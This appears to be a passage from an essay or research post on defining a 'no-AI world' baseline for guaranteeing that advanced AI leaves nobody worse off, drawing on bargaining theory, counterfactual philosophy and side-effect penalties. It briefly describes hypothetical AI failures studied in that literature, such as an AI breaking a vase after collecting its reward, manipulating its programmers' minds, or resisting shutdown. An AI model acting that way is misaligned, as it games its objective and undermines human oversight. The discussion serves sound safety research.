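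A designer who uses the no-AI world as the disagreement point must also check for this situation before applying Nash's formula, because multiplying two losses gives a positive number. The even split would score (−5) × (−5) = 25, while an outcome that left both countries with nothing would score (−40) × (−40) = 1,600. A program that only maximised the product would therefore select the second outcome.

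Dalrymple's looser "as close as possible" would avoid this deadlock. Under it, the even split would be the better outcome, because it leaves each country 5 units short of its no-AI position, while the race leaves them 20 and 30 short. How often designers would face this kind of deadlock depends on how well people would have fared without AI. If Ada and Ben would have had only 30 units each, the same 70 units would have been enough to meet the guarantee.

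## Specifying the world in which advanced AI was never built

To say whether Ada and Ben would each have had 40 units without AI or only 30, a designer has to describe the no-AI world in enough detail to show how people live in it. Dalrymple's clarification describes it in two words, "no superintelligence", and leaves at least five choices open:

- which systems count as advanced AI;
- the *point of divergence*, which is the moment at which the imagined history departs from the actual one;
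- why nobody has advanced AI in the imagined history;
- whether nobody ever builds it, or only the system under judgement is missing;
- how far into the future the comparison runs.

Each choice can raise or lower how much a person is guaranteed. The most detailed guidance on these choices comes from the philosophy of counterfactuals and technical work on AI systems that avoid side effects, both outside the bargaining literature.

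### What to remove, and from when

Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy (2026), in *A Definition of Catastrophic Performance*, use "superintelligent" only for systems that outperform human experts at virtually all intellectual tasks. If the baseline removes only such systems, the no-AI world still has the chatbots, translation programs and coding tools in wide use in 2026, and companies keep improving them until they are just short of superintelligent. That world might have new medicines that AI helped find, and many people who had lost their jobs to AI. Elsewhere in *A list of core AI safety problems*, Dalrymple refers to a status quo in which "no powerful AI systems take any actions". A system could be powerful in this sense but well short of superintelligent, so his two phrases may describe different worlds.

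Lowering the threshold for what counts as advanced AI removes more of both the harm and the good that AI has done from the baseline. It also means that the imagined history must diverge from the actual one earlier. If the systems of 2026 count as advanced, the two histories must diverge before anyone built those systems. If they don't count, the imagined history can follow the actual one up to the present, and the baseline includes everything AI has done to people so far.

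An early divergence leaves more to reconstruct. If the divergence came in 2015, a designer would have to work out more than a decade of elections, careers and marriages before beginning the comparison. Many of the people would also be different. Naiff and Goel (2023), in *Low-impact agency*, point out that lifting a finger may disturb the weather enough to delay a conception by seconds, so that a different child is born. A worldwide change to the technology industry in 2015 would alter so many conceptions that few of the children actually conceived since then would exist in the resulting world.

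### Closest worlds

David Lewis's *Counterfactuals* (1973) gives the best-known philosophical account of such comparisons. Roughly, "if A had happened, C would have happened" is true when some world in which both A and C hold is closer to the actual world than any in which A holds without C. To find out whether Ada would have had 40 units if nobody had built advanced AI, we check how many units she has in the worlds without it that are most like our own.

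Which world without advanced AI is closest to ours depends on how closeness is judged. In "Counterfactual Dependence and Time's Arrow" (1979), Lewis ranked the criteria. The most important is avoiding large, widespread violations of the actual laws of nature, followed by matching actual history exactly for as long as possible, and then by avoiding even small violations. Approximate resemblance counts for little or nothing. The closest world therefore usually matches ours until shortly before the event in question, then departs from it through a small "miracle", such as a few neurons firing differently. After that it obeys the actual laws, though it can end up very different from our world.

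Lewis also held that the ordinary reading of a counterfactual rules out reasoning backwards from an event to its causes. In an example he discusses, Jim and Jack quarrelled yesterday and Jack is still furious, so if Jim asked Jack for help today, Jack would refuse. Someone could object that Jim is too proud to ask for help after a quarrel, so if he did ask, there must have been no quarrel, and Jack would help. Lewis accepted that special contexts can call for such reasoning, but normally we hold the quarrel fixed and suppose that Jim asks anyway.

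This rule matters for the no-AI baseline because the most likely explanation for a lasting absence of AI may be a terrible one. Suppose, with invented numbers, that someone in 2026 assigns an 89% chance to advanced AI existing by 2060, 5% to a global catastrophe that ends AI research, 5% to an enforced ban and 1% to the problem proving too difficult. If she then supposes that there is no advanced AI in 2060 and infers why, the probability of a catastrophe rises to 5/11, or about 45%. Let a person's well-being be 10 after the catastrophe, 50 under the ban and 60 if AI proves too difficult. The average is about 33. An AI that used this average as the baseline could leave the person far worse off than she would have been under a ban, because the average includes the chance that a catastrophe prevented AI.

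Lewis's account avoids this result but doesn't fully specify the alternative world. On his account, we follow actual history until shortly before somebody builds the first advanced AI, and then introduce a small miracle. The miracle has to stop everybody for good, perhaps by changing a decisive vote on a treaty. A power cut wouldn't be enough, because the engineers would try again the next day. If no small change in 2026 could have stopped everybody, Lewis prefers an earlier departure from history to a larger miracle, so the designer has to search back for a moment when a small change would have been enough. There may be several such moments, leading to worlds that are equally close to ours but in which people have very different lives.

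### What keeps AI from being built

A baseline in which one particular AI stays off is much easier to describe than one in which advanced AI was never built. *Low Impact Artificial Intelligences* (Armstrong and Levinstein, 2017) describes an AI that is turned on by a signal through a wire. The wire crosses an unstable gas, which has a tiny chance of interrupting the signal. The paper writes X for the event that the signal gets through, and its baseline is the probability distribution over possible worlds given that it doesn't (¬X).

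This is an ordinary conditional probability, not one of Lewis's counterfactuals. Armstrong and Levinstein acknowledge in a footnote that a counterfactual might be better for someone interested in what X causes rather than what X is evidence for. The difference is small for their wire, because a random fluctuation in a gas is evidence of almost nothing about the rest of the world, but we could infer a great deal from the absence of AI everywhere in 2060.

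In another footnote, they acknowledge that if the signal failed, people would probably try again. If the gas blocks one signal in 1,000 and the engineers make one attempt a day, the chance that the AI stays off for 30 days is 1 in 10⁹⁰. For nobody ever to build advanced AI, similarly improbable failures would have to occur at every laboratory for as long as the comparison runs, which in Lewis's terms would be a large and widespread miracle. A world without advanced AI therefore needs a continuing cause that prevents its development, and that cause will affect people's lives in other ways.

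People would bear the least burden if advanced AI were technically impossible, since nobody would have to stop them from building it. But the methods behind the systems of 2026 would have to stop improving just below the chosen threshold, for a reason that left the rest of computing unaffected. It is hard to say what that reason could be.

An enforced ban is more realistic but more burdensome. Dalrymple's list includes effectively global limits on computing power, and infrastructure to monitor them, to keep other developers from deploying an unsafe superintelligence. The no-AI world would need similar controls indefinitely and would have to enforce them without advanced AI. As chips and algorithms improved, inspectors would have to watch smaller and smaller machines. Researchers might go to prison for publishing their work, and countries that refused to sign might face sanctions or war. Whoever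 ran the system would have a great deal of power over everyone else.

All these burdens lower the baseline of the people who would bear them. Oddly, the more oppressive the imagined enforcement, the less the AI has to do for people. If a designer assumes that a catastrophe prevented AI, the guarantee could allow almost anything.

The designer could just stipulate that nobody builds advanced AI and that life otherwise goes on as usual. This would keep the burdens of prevention out of the baseline, but somebody would still have to predict how people would live in such a world. *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* (2025) considers a similar question, in which an AI estimates the probability of an event on the assumption that its own output has no influence, perhaps because someone deletes it immediately. The assumption can be false, but if it contradicts the data the AI learned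 from, the probability is undefined and any answer could appear valid. There is no logical contradiction in a world where thousands of companies have the money, chips and knowledge to build advanced AI, no law forbids it, and none of them tries for a century. But a model trained on how people actually behave has little basis for predicting what else would be true in that world.

### Comparing with an AI that does nothing

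A *no-action baseline* avoids most of these problems. It is what happens if this AI exists but does nothing, while people and other AI systems carry on. Researchers who study side effects use such baselines to separate the damage an AI does from changes that would have happened anyway. They have defined their baselines precisely and tested some of them, though their work isn't about bargaining.

Armstrong and Levinstein give their AI the utility function

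U = u − μR

Here u rewards the task, R penalises the difference between the worlds with X and with ¬X, and μ sets the weight of the penalty. In one version, the designers describe the world with billions of variables, from the air pressure in Dhaka to the closing numbers of the Shanghai stock exchange. Writing V_w for the values these variables take in a world w, they set

R = max over w of |P(V_w | X) − P(V_w | ¬X)|

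In Krakovna, Orseau and colleagues (2018), in *Penalizing side effects using stepwise relative reachability*, the AI instead receives a penalty at every step. Its reward is

r(s_t, a_t) − β × d(s_{t+1}; s′_{t+1})

where r is the reward for the task, s_t is the state of the world at time t, a_t is the AI's action, s′ is the baseline state, d measures how far the actual state has moved from it, and β is a weight. They compare three choices of s′.

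| Baseline | State used for comparison | Known failure |
|---|---|---|
| Starting state | s_0, the world when the AI began | *Interference*: the AI blocks changes that others would make |
| Inaction | s_t^(0), the world now if the AI had done nothing from the start | *Offsetting*: the AI undoes its own useful work |
| Stepwise inaction | s_t^(t−1), the world now if the AI had done nothing instead of its latest action | The AI ignores delayed damage that it has already set in motion |

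They tested these baselines in small grid worlds. In one, a conveyor belt carried sushi to a hungry customer. With the starting-state baseline and two of the three ways of measuring d, the AI took the sushi off the belt, because eating it would be an irreversible change. In another, the AI earned a reward for rescuing a vase from a belt. With the inaction baseline, several versions collected the reward and then put the vase back on the belt to break, because it would have broken if the AI had done nothing. The stepwise baseline avoided both failures.

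Two years later, most of the same researchers recommended comparing from the start after all. *Avoiding Side Effects By Considering Future Tasks* (Krakovna, Orseau and colleagues, 2020) describes an AI that opens a door to go to the store. If it leaves the door open, the wind will knock over a vase. Under the stepwise baseline, the AI receives a penalty for the expected breakage when it opens the door, and the penalty is the same whether or not it then closes the door. An AI that compares from the start has a reason to close it.

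Some offsetting is therefore desirable. Krakovna, posting as Vika (2020), gives a more serious example in *Tradeoff between desirable properties for baseline choices in impact measures*. A self-driving car has accelerated towards a red light where a pedestrian is crossing, and it should brake even though braking offsets its own acceleration. She suggests keeping the inaction baseline and rewarding the AI only while the task stays done, so that it earns nothing for a vase it has put back on the belt. *Autonomous Alignment with Human Value on Altruism through Considerate Self-imagination* (2025) instead uses the stepwise baseline, because this baseline penalises each effect only once and never penalises inaction.

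Even "doing nothing" needs a definition. An AI driving on a winding road would crash if it did nothing, so a stepwise method would not penalize it for spilling coffee in the car, as Krakovna and colleagues noted in 2018. Their later paper defines the baseline as whatever happens by default, safe or not, and leaves the choice of default to others. The methods are also far from practical use on this scale. *AI Agents Should be Regulated* (2025) describes them as limited to relatively simple settings such as grid worlds, partly because the AI must observe the state of its surroundings.

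### Which failures carry over to the guarantee

The starting-state baseline is a shortcut that would guarantee everyone the standard of living they have on the day the AI begins work. It would guarantee too much to a 70-year-old whose health would have declined anyway, and too little to a student who would soon have earned a good salary.

Offsetting is less of a danger for the no-AI guarantee than for a side-effect penalty. *Low impact*, a page on the online reference Arbital, describes an AI that cures cancer and then takes steps to keep the annual number of deaths unchanged, because its penalty counts improvements as well as damage. The guarantee sets only a minimum, so the AI has no reason to undo a cure that leaves everyone better off. The danger returns if saving one person's life would put another person below the baseline and that person objects. The AI would then have to compensate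 the objector or forgo the cure.

An early point of divergence also puts at risk benefits that people already have. Naiff and Goel warn that reversing changes made long ago can do severe harm, because people have since made decisions that depend on them. If the baseline departs from history in 2015, every benefit of AI since then counts as a gain over the no-AI world, and the guarantee doesn't protect gains.

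The stepwise baseline has its counterpart in a guarantee that starts afresh with each new system. If every system treats the world its predecessor left behind as the baseline, none of them has to repair the predecessor's damage. The formal baseline in Marklund and colleagues' paper has this feature when applied to a series of systems. They call the world in which an agent becomes available the *contemporary state*, and define baseline value as

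V^∅ = E[Σ γ^t r*(S_{t+1})]

The sum runs over all future times from t = 0. S is the state of the world as it develops from the present with no agent deployed, r* is the designer's true reward function, and γ, which is less than 1, makes later rewards count for less. A result below V^∅ is detrimental. *Orthogonal value*, the value of a course of events unrelated to what people want, provides a second reference point for judging how bad the result is. If the baseline were 100 and the orthogonal value were 0, an agent that achieved 30 would have undone 70% of the benefits people started with.

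V^∅ also represents one designer's preferences and averages over possible outcomes, so an agent could exceed it while ruining a minority of people. *Counterfactually Safe Reinforcement Learning* (2026) comes closer to the guarantee by counting a person as harmed if an action leaves them worse off than an alternative would have, even when the action is better on average. If a treatment helps 90 people in 100 and hurts the other 10, its *harm rate* is 10%. The no-AI guarantee requires a harm rate of zero, measured against the no-AI world.

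### Removing every powerful system

Dalrymple's status quo is between a no-action baseline and a world that never had advanced AI, because the powerful systems exist but none of them acts. He uses it to keep an AI from taking more control than a task requires. The AI's score falls as the course of the world diverges from the status quo.

He recognises that this would give the AI a reason to control things unrelated to the task to make them proceed as predicted. In an extreme case from *low impact*, the AI edits its programmers' minds to make them do whatever they would have done if it had not acted. Dalrymple's remedy is to keep the AI deeply uncertain about human behaviour. It then has no predicted course to force people onto, and the best way to limit the largest possible divergence is to leave them alone. But this remedy fits badly with the no-AI guarantee, because an AI that can't predict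 what people would have done can't determine precisely how well off they would have been.

Removing all the powerful systems solves a problem with removing only one. *low impact* describes two AI systems that share a task, each ready to take over if the other stops. Each can reason that its own inaction would change almost nothing, although together they have a very large effect. Suppose Ben would have 40 units if neither system ran, and 25 if one or both did. Removing either system alone would still leave him with 25 units, so the loss of 15 units shows up only in a comparison with a world that has neither.

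Armstrong and Levinstein suggest making each AI indifferent to whether the others exist. If each system assumes that the other is off, it compares 25 with 40 and finds the harm. But this method can miss harm that the systems cause only in combination. In Armstrong and Levinstein's example, two AI systems aim a laser at an approaching asteroid, one supplying the x-coordinate and the other the y-coordinate. Each assumes that the other is off and so expects the laser to miss and little to change, but together they deflect the asteroid. The designers want this combined effect, but a harmful one could escape notice in the same way. Comparing with a world that has neither system detects both kinds of harm. This is a strong reason to use that baseline despite the difficulty of imagining a world in which nobody builds advanced AI, especially when several companies are deploying systems at once.

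### How far ahead to look

Dalrymple limits how far his AI looks ahead with a *shutdown timer*. Nothing that happens after the timer expires affects the AI's score, so it has no reason to prevent its own shutdown. The guarantee would be easier to check if it also ended when the timer expired, but the AI could then satisfy it with a plan that causes harm the following year. Naiff and Goel raise the same difficulty for side-effect penalties, which must cover a long enough period to catch delayed effects.

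If the comparison covers a longer period, a designer must decide whether later gains can make up for earlier losses in satisfying the guarantee. For example, someone who is poorer than in the no-AI world for ten years and richer for the next twenty might be better off over her lifetime.

### One person under three specifications

Ruth is a hypothetical translator who will work from 2027 to 2036 and then retire. A proposed AI would give her a life worth £33,000 a year over those ten years, counting her income and the monetary value she puts on everything else. How much more the AI owes her depends on how the no-AI world is specified.

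If governments had banned the training of large neural networks in 2015, the translation programs that later took much of a translator's work would never have appeared. If they halt AI development in 2026, existing programs stay in use but get no better, and enforcement costs her more than it would have in 2015 because many more people now have the chips and the knowledge. If only the proposed system stays off, other companies keep developing AI and she loses more of her clients.

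| £ thousand a year | Ban in 2015 | Halt in 2026 | This system never activated |
|---|---|---|---|
| Earnings from translation | 50 | 34 | 22 |
| Value to her of AI products | 0 | 6 | 8 |
| Cost to her of enforcement | −3 | −5 | 0 |
| **Baseline** | **47** | **35** | **30** |
| Proposed outcome | 33 | 33 | 33 |
| **Owed to her** | **14** | **2** | **0** |

Over ten years, the AI owes Ruth £140,000 under the 2015 ban, £20,000 under the 2026 halt, and nothing if this system alone is missing.

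The other choices also affect her baseline. If the 2026 halt somehow needed no enforcement, her baseline would be 40 and the AI would owe her £7,000 a year. If a war caused the halt, it might owe her nothing. If the halt applied only to superintelligence, translation programs would keep improving and her baseline would fall towards the figure in the last column.

Comparing the two worlds over a longer period can eliminate even the largest debt. Suppose that better medicine makes each of the first twenty years of Ruth's retirement worth £10,000 more under the proposed outcome than in the world with the 2015 ban. She loses £140,000 while she is working and gains £200,000 afterwards, so she is £60,000 better off over the thirty years and the AI owes her nothing. If each year counts for 5% less than the year before, as with a γ of 0.95, she is about £36,000 worse off. If the guarantee applies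 to every year separately, the AI still owes her the full £14,000 a year while she is working.

The 2015 ban is the best specification for Ruth, but it could be the worst for her brother. Suppose that in 2023 a program for reading scans found a tumour that his doctors had missed, and that he would otherwise have died the next year. Under the 2015 ban he would have died in 2024, so an outcome in which he dies in 2027 counts as an improvement for him. The other two specifications start with him alive and would protect him from that outcome.

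A developer who could choose the specification after seeing these figures would pick the one in the last column. *Foundations of a Time-Consistent Counterfactual Actuarial Runtime for Autonomous AI Agents* (2026) addresses a similar temptation in contracts that price the side effects of an AI agent's actions. The contract fixes the harmless default action in advance, so the agent's operator can't choose a convenient one after seeing the price. Designers could likewise settle all five choices before anyone calculates a baseline. This would limit manipulation but wouldn't make the parties impartial. Ruth already knows that she is a translator, and her brother knows what the scan found, so each can tell which specification to argue for.

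## When there is no fact about what would have happened

Designers could settle all five choices in advance and still fail to pick out a single history. Suppose they agree that a treaty signed on a certain day in 2026 stops everyone from building advanced AI, and that the comparison runs for sixty years. Ada's firm prospers in some of the histories that fit this description and fails in others, depending on the weather, whom she meets and thousands of other accidents. Perhaps one of these histories would have followed and nobody knows which, or perhaps there is no fact about which would have followed.

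### Ignorance and indeterminacy

Hájek's *Most Counterfactuals are False* quotes two stories by Robert Stalnaker that separate these possibilities. In one, Tweedledee and Tweedledum toss a fair coin, and a thief runs off with it before they can see how it landed. Tweedledee is convinced that it landed heads and Tweedledum that it landed tails. Neither has any reason for his belief, but one of them is right. In the other, the thief takes the coin before they toss it, and they argue about how it would have landed. Stalnaker sees little temptation to say that one of them must be right this time.

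A powerful AI might settle the argument over the tossed coin by finding the thief. But even if it learned everything there is to know about the coin that nobody tossed, it could only assign a 50% chance to heads.

The same thing can happen with moral questions. *Indeterminate Oughts* (Williams 2017) gives an example in which you remember exactly what you said to Mary at a party about voting for her. But your words were ambiguous, and you were drunk enough that it was unclear whether you could promise anything. You know all the underlying facts, but they don't settle whether you made a promise.

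Whether the no-AI guarantee can be met can depend on whether we merely don't know what would have happened without AI or there is no fact about it. Suppose Ada and Ben have 100 units to divide, and each person's utility again equals the units they receive. Without AI, they would have had either (60, 20) or (20, 60), with equal odds. If one of these is what would really have happened, an AI that found out which could divide the 100 units 70–30 or 30–70 accordingly, and both people would be 10 units better off than without AI. If there is no such fact, the AI has no basis for choosing between those divisions and must use one division for both histories. Each history contains only 80 units in total, but ensuring that neither person is worse off than in either history means giving each at least 60, which takes 120 units when only 100 are available.

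### Would, would not, or neither

Stalnaker and Lewis both judged counterfactuals by the closest worlds, but they disagreed about ties. Stalnaker held that one world is always closest, though it may be indeterminate which. He counted a statement as true only if it is true whichever candidate we pick. "Ada would have had 60 units" is then neither true nor false, but "Either she would have had 60 units or she would not have" is true because it holds for every candidate. Lewis allowed several worlds to be equally close and counted a counterfactual as true only if the outcome occurs in all of them. On his account, it is false that Ada would have had 60 units and also false that she would not have had 60.

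This dispute affects how a designer should word the guarantee. Suppose the AI gives Ada 50 units. On Lewis's account, "Ada would have had more than 50" is false, so a rule against giving people less than they would have had allows this outcome. But "Ada would have had 50 or fewer" is also false, so a rule that people must get at least what they would have had forbids it. On Stalnaker's account, the two wordings are equivalent, and neither determines whether giving Ada 50 units is allowed. Both accounts agree about clear cases. If the AI gives Ada only 10 units, she is worse off than she would have been, because she has more than 10 in either history.

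Hájek thinks clear cases are rare. He argues that if a process could turn out more than one way, it is false that it would have turned out any particular way, even if one outcome is far more likely than the others. Quantum mechanics leaves a tiny chance that a person who jumps will not come down, so on his view even "if I were to jump, I would come down" is false. He concludes that most everyday counterfactuals are false, though often reasonable to assert.

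Determinism would not settle what would have happened, because a hypothetical leaves out details that affect the outcome. *Consequentialism, Cluelessness, Clumsiness, and Counterfactuals* (Hájek 2024) gives the example of a trip to the pub that you did not make. "If you had gone to the pub" does not specify whether you would have arrived 17 or 18 milliseconds after a particular second, and that difference could change which children people later conceive. Even an exact arrival time would leave the rest of the world unspecified. The philosopher Caspar Hare makes the same point with a wheel of alternating red and black sectors. The force of the spin determines where the wheel stops, but "if you had spun the wheel" does not specify the force. "If nobody had built advanced AI" is much vaguer than either, since it covers the decisions of thousands of people over decades.

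Some philosophers reply that there is a fact even in such cases. Stefánsson (2017), in *Counterfactual Skepticism and Multidimensional Semantics*, proposes that there are basic facts about what would have happened, which nothing else in the world explains. Hájek (2020), in *Contra counterfactism*, rejects this view, partly because it needs a separate basic fact for every situation that might have arisen. Khoo (2022), in *No fact of the middle*, argues against such facts by considering regret. If they existed, we could not know them, so we would often not know whether it was fitting to regret a choice. Khoo argues that in some of those cases we clearly do know.

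If Stefánsson is right, there is a fact about what would have happened, and the designers just don't know it. But he describes such facts as unobservable, so an AI could not look them up, and the designers would still need a rule for dealing with many possible histories.

The designers need not accept Hájek's whole argument either. He grants that it conflicts with common sense about rough, short-term claims, such as that an old lady would be happier for a few minutes if you helped her across the street. On the commonsense view, there could well be a fact about how next year would have gone without a superintelligence, and that may be enough for a bounded task of the kind Dalrymple proposed. There is much less reason to expect a fact about how people's grandchildren would have lived.

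### Four rules for many histories

Let h be any of the *admissible* histories, meaning those that fit the designers' specification equally well, and let p(h) be its probability. Let b_i(h) be person i's utility in that history and u_i(x) their utility from outcome x. Each rule below is a different version of the no-AI guarantee. The last two columns give the shares that Ada could receive in the 60–20 example.

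| Rule | Condition for every person i | Ada's share of 100 | Ada's share of 1,000 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Expected baseline | u_i(x) ≥ Σ p(h) b_i(h) | 40 to 60 | 40 to 960 |
| Every history | u_i(x) ≥ b_i(h) for all h | None | 60 to 940 |
| Stated probability, here 50% | Pr[u_i(x) ≥ b_i(h)] ≥ 0.5 | 20 to 80 | 20 to 980 |
| Convention, here (60, 20) | u_i(x) ≥ b_i(h*), where h* is the chosen history | 60 to 80 | 60 to 980 |

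The expected baseline is (40, 40) because each person has an even chance of getting 60 or 20. That leaves 20 units to bargain over, and the direct bargain divides the total 50–50. Hájek recommends a similar fix for moral theories that compare consequences. He would weight each possible consequence by its chance of occurring if someone took the action. These chances are more stable than outcomes, since the exact way someone tosses a coin can change how it lands without changing its 50% chance of heads. Vessel, in *What Objective Consequentialism Must Be Like*, also argues that comparing actions requires probabilities even if determinism is true, for reasons unrelated to human ignorance.

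An even split meets the expected baseline but is not a Pareto improvement over either history. If the history is (60, 20), Ada loses 10 units, and if it is (20, 60), Ben does. Someone who reads the guarantee as a promise that nobody will lose may feel that averaging has changed it. A defender can answer that neither person had a secure claim to 60 units. Each had an even chance of 60 or 20, and a certain 50 is worth more than that chance to anyone whose utility equals the units received.

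The cautious alternative is to require the guarantee in every history. Williams mentions a principle that could support this: if it is wrong to bring something about, it may also be wrong to bring about a situation in which that thing has not definitely been avoided. But the AI would then have to give each person the best position they hold in any admissible history, and no single history contains all of those positions. Suppose a million people might each have bought a ticket in a lottery with a prize of £1 million, and each of them wins in some history. The AI would have to provide a million prizes, or £1 trillion.

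If the designers guarantee only a stated probability that people do at least as well as without AI, they can ignore unlikely histories. With only two histories, the amount each person requires jumps from 20 units for a 50% guarantee to 60 for a 51% guarantee. The designers must also decide whether the probability applies to each person separately or to everyone at once. Under an even split, Ada and Ben each have a 50% chance of doing at least as well as without AI, but there is no chance that both do. A 60–40 split gives a 50% chance that both do.

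This gap grows with the number of people. Hájek describes a coin with a 99.9999% chance of landing heads. Anyone who says of each toss that the coin would land heads is committed to saying that it would land heads 100 million times in a row. But the expected number of tails in 100 million tosses is 100, and the chance of no tails is about 4 in 10⁴⁴. Similarly, a 99.9999% guarantee for each of 8 billion people would leave up to about 8,000 of them below the baseline on average, so a designer could not honestly tell the public that nobody would be worse off.

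Choosing one history by convention avoids probabilities. Williams (2014), in *Decision-Making Under Indeterminacy*, argues that a rational person facing indeterminacy must resolve it by an arbitrary choice, which then limits later choices. Without that limit, an AI could judge Ada by the history in which she has 20 units and Ben by the one in which he has 20, and leave both of them with 20. Using the same history for both prevents this, but whoever does badly in that history still has reason to object. With (60, 20) as the convention, the direct bargain gives Ada 70 units and Ben 30, and the only explanation Ben can get for the difference is that somebody had to choose a history.

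### Prospects and lives

Applying the filter to a gamble as a whole gives an *ex ante* guarantee, which compares what each person can expect with AI and without it. Applying it to each result gives an *ex post* guarantee, which is about how each life turns out.

If the AI tosses a coin to decide whether to divide the 100 units 90–10 or 10–90, Ada and Ben each expect 50, which is enough ex ante. But the loser gets only 10, less than in either no-AI history, so the toss fails ex post.

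But an ex post guarantee still needs a baseline, and the designer cannot use the life each person would otherwise have led, because there is no fact about what that life would have been. The designer could instead require every life to turn out at least as well as the expected baseline. An even split would then pass and the coin toss would fail. This version seems the best available, because it stops the AI from gambling with people's lives without entitling each person to the best luck they might have had. Its weakness, as with averaging in the 2060 example, is that any catastrophe among the admissible histories lowers the baseline.

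*Obligation and Regret When There is No Fact of the Matter* (Hare 2011) helps explain why the two guarantees differ. Philosophers distinguish what you ought to do given your evidence from what you ought to do given the merits of your options. If a respectable doctor unknowingly gives you poisonous pills, you ought to take them in the first sense and throw them away in the second. Hare argues that the second sense covers two different things, namely what there is most reason to do and what a fully informed well-wisher would want you to do.

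Suppose Ada would have equal odds of getting 60 or 20 units in the no-AI world, and the AI offers her a gamble that pays 80 or 10 with equal odds. The gamble raises her expected gain from 40 to 45, so a calculation of expected gains favours accepting it. But a well-wisher who could foresee that the gamble would pay 10 would prefer the no-AI prospect for her. The well-wisher can foresee the gamble's result because Ada actually takes it, but there is no fact about whether she would have got 60 or 20 in a history that never happens. An ex ante guarantee follows the expected gains, while an ex post guarantee tries to give people outcomes that a fully informed well-wisher could accept.

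### What more resources can settle

If the AI raises the total to 1,000 units, it can satisfy all four rules at once. Giving Ada and Ben 60 units each leaves 880, and splitting the remainder evenly brings each of them to 500, more than eight times what either has in the better history. People who expect advanced AI to create enormous wealth can therefore hope that indeterminacy will seldom matter.

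The hope depends on which histories are admissible. If we added one far-fetched history in which Ada has 950 units, protecting her and Ben in every history would take 1,010 units, and the permitted set would be empty again. The expected baseline would hardly change if that history were very improbable. A designer who insists on protecting people in every history therefore has a strong motive to leave out histories that empty the set, and needs a principled reason for doing so.

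More resources also don't help people who want something that cannot grow. Suppose Ada and Ben care only about their share of the total. In one history Ada has 75% and Ben has 25%, and in the other the shares are reversed. Protecting both in every history would take 150% of the total. With the expected baseline, each needs 50%, so only an even split is possible, and neither gains by agreeing to it. The same conflict arises when Ada becomes president in one history and Ben does in the other, since there is only one presidency. It can also arise from external preferences, which are preferences about other people's lives. If Ada wants a practice banned everywhere and Ben wants it allowed everywhere, more wealth helps only if one of them would give way in exchange for it.

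### Agreeing before the uncertainty ends

Economists have studied bargaining with an uncertain disagreement point since the late 1980s, without AI in mind. They ask whether the parties should settle at once, using their expected positions, or wait to find out what would happen if they disagreed. A rule satisfies *disagreement point concavity* if nobody does better by waiting, on average. For two equally likely disagreement points, d and e, the condition is

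F(S, ½d + ½e) ≥ ½F(S, d) + ½F(S, e)

Here S is the feasible set, F(S, d) lists the utilities the rule gives the parties when the disagreement point is d, and the inequality must hold for every party. *Efficient Solutions to Bargaining Problems with Uncertain Disagreement Points* (Bossert and Peters, 1999) refers readers to Thomson and Chun's *Bargaining with Uncertain Disagreement Points* (1990) and their companion article for the details of this condition.

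The *egalitarian* solution, which gives every party the same gain in utility and makes that gain as large as possible, satisfies the condition. Suppose it gives each party a gain of g from d and k from e. If the parties wait, each gets on average its expected baseline plus (g + k)/2. Because the feasible set includes lotteries, settling now can give them the same average utilities. The equal gain is as large as possible, so settling now gives each party at least (g + k)/2 over its expected baseline. The same reasoning works for any number of parties, and for gains in fixed proportions such as two to one.

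The Nash solution passes this test in the 60–20 example. Waiting gives Ada 70 or 30 units, for an average of 50, and settling on the expected baseline also gives her 50. But the solution can fail when utility is not proportional to units, as in the earlier case where Ada's utility is the square root of her units and Ben's equals his. If, without AI, Ben would have had 25 units and Ada either 0 or 64 with equal odds, her no-AI utility is 0 or 8. Waiting then gives Ada a utility of 5 or about 8.3, for an average of 6.7, while settling on her expected no-AI utility of 4 gives her about 6.5, so she would rather wait. Ben would rather settle, because settling raises his expected utility from about 52.8 to 57.6.

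A designer who wants everyone to gain by settling early can use the egalitarian solution, but unlike the Nash solution, it requires comparing one person's gains with another's.

*Axioms concerning uncertain disagreement points in 2-person bargaining problems* (Chun, 2021) derives a class of "linear" solutions from conditions about uncertain disagreement points. The class includes the Nash, egalitarian and Kalai-Rosenthal solutions. *On the axiomatic theory of bargaining* (2022) explains that the Kalai-Rosenthal solution moves from the disagreement point towards the highest utility each party could reach if the others did not have to receive at least their disagreement utilities. Since the Nash solution belongs to this class, membership does not ensure that both parties gain by settling early.

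*Characterizing the Nash and Raiffa bargaining solutions by disagreement point axioms* (1991) derives the Nash solution mainly from a different condition, which requires the parties to keep the same agreement if the disagreement point moves part of the way towards it. In the 60–20 example, the expected baseline of (40, 40) leads to 50–50, and so would (45, 45). Gains along the way to an agreement would therefore not reopen it, though the condition does not settle whether the parties should wait.

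Averaging suits parties who care about expected utility. Bossert and Peters consider pessimists, who judge an uncertain bargain by the smaller of their two possible gains. They look for rules that cannot be improved for every pessimist at once. For a given feasible set, such a rule must follow a fixed route from whichever disagreement point applies, never reducing anyone's gain along the way, until no further improvement is possible. One such route keeps everyone's gains equal. If the parties are optimists, who look only at their larger possible gain, no rule can meet the corresponding requirement.

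Pessimists in the 60–20 example would like an agreement to divide the units 70–30 or 30–70, depending on the history. Each would gain 10 units either way, whereas an even split could leave either of them 10 units below their disagreement point. But they can carry out the history-dependent agreement only if somebody eventually finds out which disagreement point was correct. The economists' model differs most from the no-AI baseline here. If the parties are merely ignorant of the history, they can wait, because an AI may one day supply the answer, but if there is no fact to find, they would wait for ever. They could toss a coin to choose between the histories, but the result would give Ben no better reason to accept 30 units than any other convention would.

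### Who sets the odds

The expected baseline turns a dispute about what would have happened into a dispute about probabilities. If p is the probability of (60, 20), Ada's expected baseline is 20 + 40p and Ben's is 60 − 40p. Under the direct bargain, Ada receives

(100 + (20 + 40p) − (60 − 40p)) / 2 = 30 + 40p

Raising p from 50% to 60% gives her 4 more units, all of which come from Ben's share. She still has a motive to argue for a higher p when the total is larger. With 1,000 units to divide, she receives 480 + 40p, so each percentage point still gives her 0.4 units.

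If objective chances exist for the relevant histories, as Hájek assumes, they would be the best way to settle p. An AI could in principle estimate them, and everyone who accepted its estimate would agree about the baseline. But chances conditional only on the absence of AI would again give too much weight to catastrophes. Starting from the signing of a treaty reduces this problem but does not eliminate it, because the designers must still discard histories in which the treaty breaks down, and the remaining histories may be those with the harshest enforcement.

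The result of giving every history the same weight depends on how the designers count the histories, even though the method looks neutral. Greaves, in *Cluelessness*, defends this kind of reasoning for simple cases in which we have no idea which action would turn out better. Suppose Ben can reach his 60 units as either a farmer or a merchant, and the designers list these as separate histories. Ada then has 60 units in only one of three histories, so p falls to a third and her share to about 43, although nothing about either person's life has changed.

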